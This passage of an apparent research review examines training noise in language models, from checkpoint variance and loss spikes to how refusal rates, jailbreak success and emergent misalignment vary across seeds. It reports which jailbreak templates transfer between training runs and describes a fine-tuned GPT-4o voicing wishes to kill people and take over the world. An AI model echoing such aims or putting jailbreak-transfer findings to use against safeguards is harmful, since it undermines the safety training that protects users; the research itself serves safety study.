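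On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the developers found that models usually swung between the more common answer and the less common one. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% and one that always answers "no" scores 40%. Switching from one answer to the other can therefore move the score by 20 points even though the model has learned and forgotten nothing. An ordinary error bar does not capture this variation. Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ as a benchmark with low sampling noise and high checkpoint noise.

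*Olmo 3* repeated the analysis for mid-training, using checkpoints from five preliminary runs. This time it removed CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of a piece of code, from its average for programming tests because the noise in CruxEval would have swamped the other scores. It still considered the skill worth measuring.

### Telling noise from learning

A standard deviation over late checkpoints counts every movement as noise, including steady improvement. If a score rises by exactly 0.1 points per checkpoint, 30 checkpoints have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points even with no noise. One alternative that Heineman and colleagues tried takes the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next and subtracts the average improvement, so a steady rise gives zero. Across benchmarks it agreed closely with their main measure (R² of 0.95), so trends probably didn't distort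 their results much.

Madaan and colleagues measured whether later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones. Their monotonicity is a rank correlation between a run's scores and a list that always rises. Leaving ties aside, it works out as

monotonicity = share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher − share in which it scores lower

It is 1 if the score always rises and about 0 if the order looks random. With 21 checkpoints, each run has 210 pairs.

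Monotonicity on MMLU was 0.09 in the standard format, where models answer by letter. The later of two checkpoints scored higher in only about 55% of pairs. In the cloze format, where models answer with text, monotonicity was 0.95, or about 98% of pairs. The weights and questions were the same in both formats. The models got steadily better at the questions, while their scores in the standard format fluctuated around chance.

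A score that has been flat and noisy can also rise abruptly. In the 13-billion-parameter run mentioned earlier, the standard score jumped after about 800 billion tokens and exceeded the cloze score from then on. This jump differs from noise because the score stayed up and its smooth version jumped at the same time. Large, fully trained models also do better in the standard format. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.7% in that format and 60.6% in the cloze format.

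Checkpoint noise measured before the jump would not have predicted it. A developer who accurately estimated a snapshot's noise at 700 billion tokens could still have been wrong about the same run at 900 billion.

### Why late checkpoints become steadier

Checkpoint noise arises because each update depends on one batch of text, and different batches pull the weights in slightly different directions. The learning rate determines how far the weights move in response. A model with a single weight shows the effect. Let x be the distance of the weight from its best value, and let the loss be cx²/2, where the curvature c says how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient, the slope of the loss at the current weight, is cx. With a learning rate η, each step gives

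new x = (1 − ηc) × old x + η × batch noise

Without batch noise, x shrinks towards zero as long as ηc is less than 2. With noise, x never settles. For small ηc, its long-run variance is approximately

variance of x ≈ η × variance of batch noise / 2c

Reducing the learning rate to a tenth therefore reduces the variance to about a tenth and the typical distance from the best value to about a third. This is partly why developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining.

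Averaging weights has a similar effect. Score averaging changes only the measurement, whereas weight averaging (or merging) combines the weights of several checkpoints into a new model, in which part of the random movement cancels. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, showed how this relates to the learning rate. Suppose that a run saves four checkpoints, starting from weights θ, and that the updates between them are g₁, g₂ and g₃. The checkpoints are then θ, θ − g₁, θ − g₁ − g₂ and θ − g₁ − g₂ − g₃, and their average is

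θ − (¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃)

The later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Weighting the checkpoints differently corresponds to a different learning rate decline. The equivalence is approximate, because a model trained with a falling learning rate would have passed through different weights and received different updates.

Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on a model that has 16.3 billion parameters and uses 1.4 billion of them per token. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on another 400 billion in two separate branches. In one branch they lowered the learning rate, and in the other they kept it constant and then merged checkpoints. The merged model averaged 63.95 across benchmarks, and the model trained with a falling rate averaged 62.67, but for each method they reported the checkpoint with the highest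 average.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes merging in a much larger run, which trained a model with 120 billion parameters. The learning rate was constant for the first 20 trillion tokens, apart from a short warm-up, and scores were noisy from one checkpoint to the next. At regular intervals, the developers merged recent checkpoints over three different spans and kept the best merge. Its average score on 12 benchmarks was 2 to 4 points higher than that of the latest ordinary checkpoint. This advantage almost disappeared over the last five trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak.

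Picking the best of three merges inflates the result a little, but the developers did the same at the end of training, when it added almost nothing to the score. Most of the earlier gap between the merged models and the checkpoints must therefore have been real. This means that a single checkpoint from the middle of a run with a constant learning rate understates what the model could do after a merge or a short period of learning rate decay.

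*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a similar result after comparing 22 merges of checkpoints from the final phase of training with a single late checkpoint. The best merges brought only small gains, mainly in German.

Some developers now leave out the learning-rate decline. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. All but the smallest finished pretraining at their peak learning rate, and mid-training then began from an average of the last few checkpoints. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints, saved 25 steps apart, with more weight on the later ones, so the released weights are not those of any single step in the run.

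### How a loss spike happens

A loss spike is a sudden, usually brief jump in training loss during a run that is otherwise improving smoothly. The one-weight model shows the basic mechanism. If ηc is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηc is below −1. Each step then overshoots the best value and lands further away on the other side, so the loss keeps growing.

In a real network the curvature changes from place to place, so a spike can end by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The lowest points of this loss form a curved valley whose sides are steeper in some places than in others. With a learning rate of 0.95, the weights bounce between the steep sides and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11. Whether spikes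 in large runs work the same way is an open question.

The optimiser can raise the step size above this limit even if the learning rate stays the same. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. A setting called β₂ controls how slowly the average changes. At 0.999 it reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps, and at 0.95 roughly the last 20. After a period of small gradients, the average is low. If the gradients then grow, a slow average lags behind, and dividing by it makes the steps too large for a while.

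*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model with ten million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, the running average in some layers fell to about 0.999 of its previous value at each step, as it does when new gradients add almost nothing. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes. Spikes can also occur when developers enlarge the batch mid-run and raise the learning rate with it. *COPUS* (2026) attributes these spikes to Adam's lag, because the average still reflects gradients from before the change.

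Another cause is growth in attention logits, the scores a model gives to pairs of tokens. The model converts these scores exponentially into shares of attention that add up to one. A token whose logit is higher than another's by 1 gets 2.7 times the share, and one whose logit is higher by 10 gets about 22,000 times the share. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) explains that attention logits can grow steadily during training until nearly all the attention falls on single tokens and the gradients spike.

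According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of Kimi K2 identified such growth in certain parts of the attention mechanism as the main cause of spikes. Their remedy, QK-Clip, scales down the weights that produce the logits. *Motif 3* (2026) reports early tests in which QK-Clip shrank some of these weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.

The logits for the next token can also grow, and the problem there seems to be rounding. Adam can make them all drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But many models compute with 16-bit numbers, which have few digits. That format can distinguish logits of 0.2 and 0.9, but it rounds both 300.2 and 300.9 to 300.

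Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that this rounding error grew rapidly before what they call a time-bomb spike, a failure from which the run does not recover. They compared two 404-million-parameter models trained with different learning rates. The two losses were nearly identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to rise and kept rising. In their experiments, either computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers or training it with a simpler optimiser prevented such failures. The models were small and the learning rates deliberately high, so it is unclear how often this happens in large commercial runs.

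### How developers detect and undo spikes

The traditional response to a loss spike is to restart from an earlier checkpoint. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. *COPUS* reports that the engineers restarted each time from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Chen and colleagues tested the same remedy in small models and found that skipping the batch only postponed the next spike. They concluded that the spikes came partly from the state of the weights or the optimiser, not only from the data.

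*K2-Horizon* gives an unusually detailed account of spikes in a recent large run. Its detector compares the current loss with the median loss over a recent stretch of training:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of the loss from that median, and the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

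By this definition, the 375-billion-parameter model had 154 spikes in the 450,000 pretraining steps that led to its final weights. Another 222 occurred in steps that the developers discarded when they returned to an earlier checkpoint. They rolled back 40 times, by as many as 4,217 steps. Size alone does not explain the rollbacks, since the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family needed 43, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13 in 1.1 million steps.

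A program made many of these decisions. Every half hour it checked the recent losses, and if ten consecutive steps all exceeded 0.97 and one exceeded 1.2, it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the losses rose. Towards the end of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88. Earlier warning would be difficult, because the size of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it.

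Spikes also continued throughout training. In the runs with a constant learning rate, 43% to 67% of spikes began in the first 40% of training. In the smallest model, whose learning rate began falling early, 91% did. The developers think a falling rate probably suppresses later spikes, which would fit the one-weight model.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes similar trouble in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks helped for a while, but the spikes came back. The developers traced them to extreme values in the layers where the model sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. They limited those values to a fixed range. When a spike occurred, an automatic system also rolled training back a little and temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts. Both measures worked, but the developers say they do not fully understand why.

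Developers also look for instability before they commit to a design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stress test that involved training models at twice the best learning rate. Models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, had far fewer loss spikes than those trained with a version of Adam, even though gradients were typically larger with Muon.

A run usually recovers from a brief spike, so most spikes probably have little effect on the final scores. Exceptions include the two PolyPythias outliers, whose losses had spiked. Rollbacks also add to the variation between runs. A second run of the same recipe would spike at different times and need different rollbacks, so it would keep different stretches of training.

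### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers after a grader scores them. Faults can compound because a damaged model writes worse answers and then learns from them. Reward collapse is a steep fall in the average score the grader gives. Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in which the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the grader has few differences to reward.

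Reward collapse can have a purely technical cause. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that current systems generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. The two programs do their arithmetic differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The updates are therefore based on slightly different probabilities from those used to generate the answers.

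*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by using a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. In one comparison, two runs trained a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba model on mathematics and differed only in the generation program. With the ordinary program, the average training reward rose to 0.574, then began to fall after step 280 and dropped to 0.255. The reward on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching program, the training reward reached 0.753 and the reward on the competition problems reached 0.534.

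A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, failed in stages. Its reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, began to fall again at about step 1,610 and was close to zero by about step 1,665. A model that worked at one checkpoint could therefore have been useless at another 55 steps later. A common measure of how far each update moves the model stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell.

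In another test with this model, the researchers checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the intended direction in the program that writes the answers. The probability moved in the wrong direction for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when they used the matching program.

*Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) notes that using the same 16-bit number format in both programs can reduce collapses, but that differences in low-level code and in how the work is divided among processors also contribute to the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training proceeds, rather than being a fixed rounding error. Its method stabilised training at several model sizes by lowering the learning rate when the average answer suddenly became longer, which served as an early warning.

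Scores also move between nearby checkpoints of runs that do not collapse. How much they appear to move depends heavily on the measure. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reports results every 100 steps on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 128 answers per problem:

| Measure, in % | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 600 | Step 700 | Step 800 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
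| Average share of correct answers | 10.5 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 tries | 41.9 | 41.5 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 45.7 | 41.5 |

The average rises smoothly, while the share of problems solved at least once falls by 6 points and then rises by 11. Much of that swing may be sampling noise. If the researchers estimated this share in the usual way from the 128 answers per problem, a single correct answer among all 3,840 adds 1.7 points when the model's other answers to that problem are all wrong.

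The same run also shows a possible sign of lost variety. On another competition, AMC 2023, the average share of correct answers rose from 36% to 51% over 1,000 steps, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 95% to 92%. The model became more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally, but it didn't solve more problems overall.

Repeating a test on the same checkpoint is the most direct way to separate sampling noise from changes in the weights. *SAVOR* (2026) reports such repeats for on-policy distillation, a method related to reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a stronger model gives them. With the standard method, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 11.3% at step 150 to 10.5% at step 300. Repeated tests of the step-150 checkpoint differed by at most 0.27 points, so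 sampling noise is unlikely to explain the fall.

Short tests make such distinctions harder. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports results on a 19-item test for the two reinforcement-learning runs that produced the released models. Checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 items, a range of 26 percentage points, and these were among the steadier runs. Some of that variation is probably chance, but each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that passed at least 18 items, which suggests that some of it was real. The developers released the top-scoring checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate the reported score. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) instead averages accuracy over five consecutive tests before looking for a run's peak, so that one lucky checkpoint has less effect.

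## Repeated runs with safety training: refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal test includes both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded in a way meant to get past the model's safety training. The model's answers are free text, so a judge, usually another language model, labels each one as a refusal or not.

Average capability scores mostly stay similar when a developer repeats a pretraining run. Whether refusal rates also stay similar has to be tested separately, because a model can become more or less likely to refuse without losing any knowledge.

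### Noise with the weights unchanged

Two tests of identical weights can give different refusal rates. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 plain harmful requests 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, 24.9% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

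That figure depends on how answers are labeled, the temperature, and the topic of the request. It drops to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. Across five answers to the same request at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, labels differed on 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1.0, they differed on 13% to 24%. Most requests for copyrighted text got mixed labels, while requests about self-harm got very consistent ones.

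For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single answers with the majority label of all 20 answers. They disagreed about 7.5% of the time. Single answers disagreed with the majority of five answers at the same temperature 1.3% of the time at temperature zero and 9.7% of the time at temperature 1.0.

One answer per request gives the right refusal rate on average, and chance errors on individual requests largely cancel, so an error on one request in 13 shifts the overall rate by much less than 7.5 points. Suppose a quarter of the 876 requests had an even chance of a refusal and each of the others always got the same response. By Miller's formula, the refusal rates from repeated tests would then have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) similarly reports that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped in repeated tests at a temperature of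 zero, but the flips nearly cancelled in the averages.

The judge is a bigger problem, because its errors may not cancel out. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. One labeled 87.0% of them as refusals and the other 80.4%. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for one judge. The measured share of harmful answers from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Refusal rates from different runs are therefore comparable only if the judge and its instructions stay the same.

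### Repeating the post-training

Most research on seeds and safety starts from one released model and repeats only the later training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion on two general question-and-answer datasets from which earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. They used five seeds for each of the six combinations of model and training data and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which produced 150 checkpoints from 30 runs.

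Fraser and colleagues' harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. In the case they picked out of many as the most extreme, the Llama model scored between 0.73 and 0.82 across five runs with different seeds, after four passes through one dataset. If the scores are normally distributed, that 9-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. Randomness in the answers could account for at most 2 of those 4 points. The typical spread across seeds was smaller than in this case.

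Some of their conclusions held for every seed, including that training on the two original datasets made the models substantially more harmful. The Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues measured how seeds affect the loss of safety training, while several studies from 2026 repeat the safety training itself. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model to refuse. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, differed by up to 8 points. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed this larger variation.

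Other results vary less between seeds. *DACE* (2026) reports three runs of each of two safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of adversarial prompts, the methods differed by 2.35 points, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.75 and 0.17. On the main safety tests, the differences between methods were tens of times larger than the spread between seeds. The methods also differed slightly in how well the models followed instructions and answered harmless requests, but the paper treats those differences as noise.

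*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a method that reduces over-refusal, using five seeds on each of three models. The method kept its overall advantage, with no noticeable loss of safety. *HARC* (2026) reports three runs of a method that makes models harder to jailbreak, and the gains on a Llama model were stable. The competing methods were run only once, so the comparison does not show how much their results vary.

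Comparing two methods with a single seed can mislead. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to make released models harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. In one simulated attack with three seeds, the RepNoise models had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, and the BECON models had 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6, where lower is better. RepNoise scored better only with the first seed, which the paper used for its main results. A second attack gave the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 20 points for RepNoise. How much a safety result varies between seeds therefore depends heavily on the training method.

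Repeating training even a few times is often too expensive. *SHARD* (2026) instead uses five new answers per prompt from two finished models, because retraining all its models with new seeds was unaffordable. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining.

Stable results may also be more common in published papers than in practice. Researchers usually repeat runs to support their own method, and a method that lost its advantage with a second seed would be less likely to be published. More importantly, runs that all start from the same released model can't show any variation from pretraining.

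Differences between base models can stay hidden until late in post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and gave each copy a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After identical supervised fine-tuning, a copy given web text and one given safety-related text refused about equally often. Identical preference optimisation then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The standard deviations across three post-training seeds were only 0.8 and 0.1. Because the experiment changed the text deliberately, it does not show how much difference a new pretraining seed would make.

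### Repeating the pretraining as well

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* makes that comparison. Its base models come from DataDecide, an open collection of models trained on 25 recipes that differ only in pretraining data. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three runs of a one-billion-parameter model with different seeds, which set both the starting weights and the data order.

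The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and then preference optimisation. Each of the resulting 150 models answered all 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the share of coherent answers that were not refusals. They then measured how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models.

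With only 20 answers per prompt, even two profiles of the same model would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how well each profile agrees with itself. They split the 20 answers into two halves of 10 and calculated the correlation h between the profiles from the two halves. A profile based on all 20 answers is more reliable than one based on 10, so the formula adjusts for the extra answers:

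reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For example, if h is 0.896 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.945. For the main recipe, the average raw correlation was 0.930 between two models built on the same base model and 0.767 between two models from different pretraining runs. Dividing these by 0.945 gives about 0.984 and 0.812, close to the published averages for that recipe.

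The researchers also checked the correction by repeating the post-training of 12 models with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the processors. Each new model had a raw correlation of about 0.945 with its original. After correction, the average was 0.9999, as it should be for two models that behave alike.

The table shows the main results for all 25 recipes. A near-certain jailbreak is a prompt that one model answers at least nine times in ten. The fourth column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model, and shows their success on the other model relative to their success on the first.

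| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Near-certain jailbreaks that are near-certain on both | Relative success of the strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new post-training seed hardly changed which prompts worked. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three changes ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. Two runs of one recipe therefore differed in which prompts worked almost as much as two runs on different data.

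Most jailbreaks carry over from one run to another, although the study's title could suggest that they rarely do. With a correlation of 0.811, one run's profile accounts for about two thirds of the variation in another's, and the strongest prompts worked 93% as often on the second run. Some requests are easy for every model to refuse, and some jailbreaks work on nearly every model.

The researchers removed this shared part for 1,212 prompts that combine harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings that fit many requests. They estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The remainders correlated at only about 0.42 between runs of the same recipe, but at about 0.95 between models built on the same run. So pretraining runs differ most in which combinations of template and request succeed.

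### Rankings of attacks and reruns of a seed

Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Picking a template at random would produce a match about 1% of the time. Each template's score came from 5 to 24 prompts, so near-ties and sampling noise explain some of the changes in the top template, including many of those in pairs that share a pretraining run.

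Larger differences between templates were also unreliable across runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases on a second run of the same recipe, but in only 2.2% with a new post-training seed. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time. A developer who ranks attacks on one model and defends the next pretraining run against only the top few could easily prepare for the wrong attacks.

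The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers compared each model that had a new post-training seed with 75 reference profiles, one for each run. The closest match was the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. Identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they got 24 out of 50 right.

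The seed itself doesn't cause these distinctive weaknesses. The researchers pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. After post-training, the average correlation among the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Nearly all the blocks of weights differed after one step, probably because of the rounding effects described earlier. By the end, the reruns were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as a run with a new seed was.

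Two further runs combined the starting weights of one seed with the data order of another. Sharing either the starting weights or the data order made no detectable difference to the correlation. So unless the training software is fully deterministic, recording the seed will not let a developer recreate a model with the same weak points.

The researchers also traced part of the difference between runs to a signal inside the models that is stronger on prompts they refuse. On each prompt, they set the strength of this signal in one model to its value in a model from another pretraining run, after adjusting for differences in scale. Changing this one number per prompt closed about half the gap between the usual correlation for models from different runs and the correlation for models built on the same run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. Much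 of the difference between runs therefore seems to lie in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal.

### How often jailbreaks work

A correlation between profiles doesn't measure their overall level. If one model answered every jailbreak 5 percentage points more often than another, their profiles would still correlate perfectly. The 0.984 correlation for a new post-training seed therefore does not mean that the two models are equally safe.

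In a separate check in the same study, the researchers repeated preference optimisation with three seeds on OLMo 2 1B, another open model. The three runs' profiles correlated at 0.98 or more, yet their refusal rates on seven sets of prompts differed by between 2.8 and 7.6 points. When the researchers repeated a run with the same seed, refusal rates stayed within 1.6 points.

The researchers averaged the profile of each of the 150 models. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in these averages, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The training data thus seems to matter more for how often jailbreaks succeed than for which ones succeed.

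The shares are very uncertain. The 95% range is 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. With a different judge, the order reversed, to 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run. On harmless prompts, the run accounted for 72% and the recipe for 12%. There is good evidence that the recipe and both kinds of seed affect the refusal rate, but not enough to tell which matters most.

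With the original judge, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs of the same recipe and another 2.1 points between post-training seeds. On a test with 3,212 prompts, independent variation from prompt to prompt could produce at most 0.9 points by Jordan's formula, so some runs must be more cautious overall than others. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues had a seed standard deviation of about 0.2 points on HellaSwag.

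Non-refusal rates vary so much between models trained with the same recipe that it is hard to compare recipes. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points among the averages of the 25 recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The tested models were part of those averages, which probably made the agreement look a little better than it was. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

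### Would larger models behave alike?

The largest models in the study have one billion parameters, far fewer than most current assistants. For the main recipe, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The effect shows no sign of disappearing over this range, but results from three small sizes are weak evidence about models with a hundred billion parameters.

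All the base models also come from one family and share an architecture. The researchers did test whether the result depended on the examples used to teach refusal. When they replaced the safety data in supervised fine-tuning with examples from other public collections, the correlation dropped by almost the same amount, 0.178 instead of 0.175.

The judge is a more serious weakness because it labelled many refusals as compliance. In a sample of answers from the 150 models, it counted 55% as non-refusals, while two of the researchers counted 30%. Adjusting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

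Such errors could also exaggerate the contrast between pretraining runs. Two models built on the same base model often give nearly identical answers, so the judge tends to make the same mistake on both. To test this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Before any correction for sampling noise, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.156 (95% range 0.036 to 0.294) when measured with their labels and by 0.203 when measured with the judge's. The effect therefore does not depend on the judge alone, though the judge may make it look larger.

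These results are hardest to extrapolate to models with more safety training. The main recipe's models refused only 70% to 78% of plain harmful requests, as scored by the judge, and many commercial developers put much more effort into refusals. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning stages that normally follow in the post-training recipe they used, although those stages add no safety data.

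Heavier training could make the overall rate more stable because a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for variation. It would not necessarily make the remaining failures more alike. If every run learned to resist the jailbreaks that now work on all of them, the remaining failures might be mostly those that differ between runs. This is a guess, and the failures could instead become more alike, since the larger models studied by Fehlauer and colleagues did so late in pretraining.

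The study suggests that if a developer repeats the same post-training on the same base model, most weak points will remain, even if the refusal rate changes by several percentage points. It did not test what happens when the post-training recipe also changes.

A direct test on larger models would take a lot of compute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* puts each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues at about 15,000 GPU-hours. Its researchers knew of no earlier study, at any model size, that had repeated a whole pretraining run, given the resulting models the same safety training, and compared which jailbreaks worked.

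## Safety behaviour as training continues

Training often continues after a safety test. How long a measured refusal rate stays valid depends on how fast the model's refusal behaviour changes during training and whether it changes at the same point in every run.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues named it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In response to questions unrelated to programming, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training examples contained neither.

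Fraser and colleagues found that any fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so a drop in safety after training on insecure code does not by itself show that the insecure code caused it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) therefore trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutrally worded sentence openings three times, and a judge scored every completion from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

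They repeated this with two seeds for 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The gap was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, with one seed in three, and with neither in seven. In the table of the five affected models, an asterisk marks a significant gap. Runs lasted about 40 steps, and the last safe step is the last checkpoint before the gap became significant.

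| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | – | 32 |

The three mixed results are weak evidence that the seed matters. Llama's gap of 0.99 counted as no effect while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 counted as an effect, so the grouping depends partly on the significance cutoff. Still, seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seed gave every model the same order of training examples, that order may have been unusually harmful, but two seeds are too few to tell.

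The timing also differed between seeds. Qwen3-235B showed no significant gap until after step 24 with seed 100, but the gap was already significant soon after step 12 with seed 200. A developer who tested only seed 100 and decided to stop at step 20 would have ended up with a misaligned model on seed 200.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, because by the last safe step the models had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. But a gap that is not significant may not be zero, and whether stopping early works can depend on the seed. They also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed as truthful as its secure copy until step 20, when it had fully learned the coding task, but with the other its truthfulness began to fall around step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task.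 Llama-3.1-70B also lost truthfulness late with one seed, and before learning any of the task with the other.

### How sudden the change is

Eight checkpoints per run give only a rough idea of how quickly behaviour changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model on medical or mathematical data and tested it every two training steps. Each kind of data had a clean, a mildly bad and a strongly bad version. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate people, and for hallucination, meaning made-up facts.

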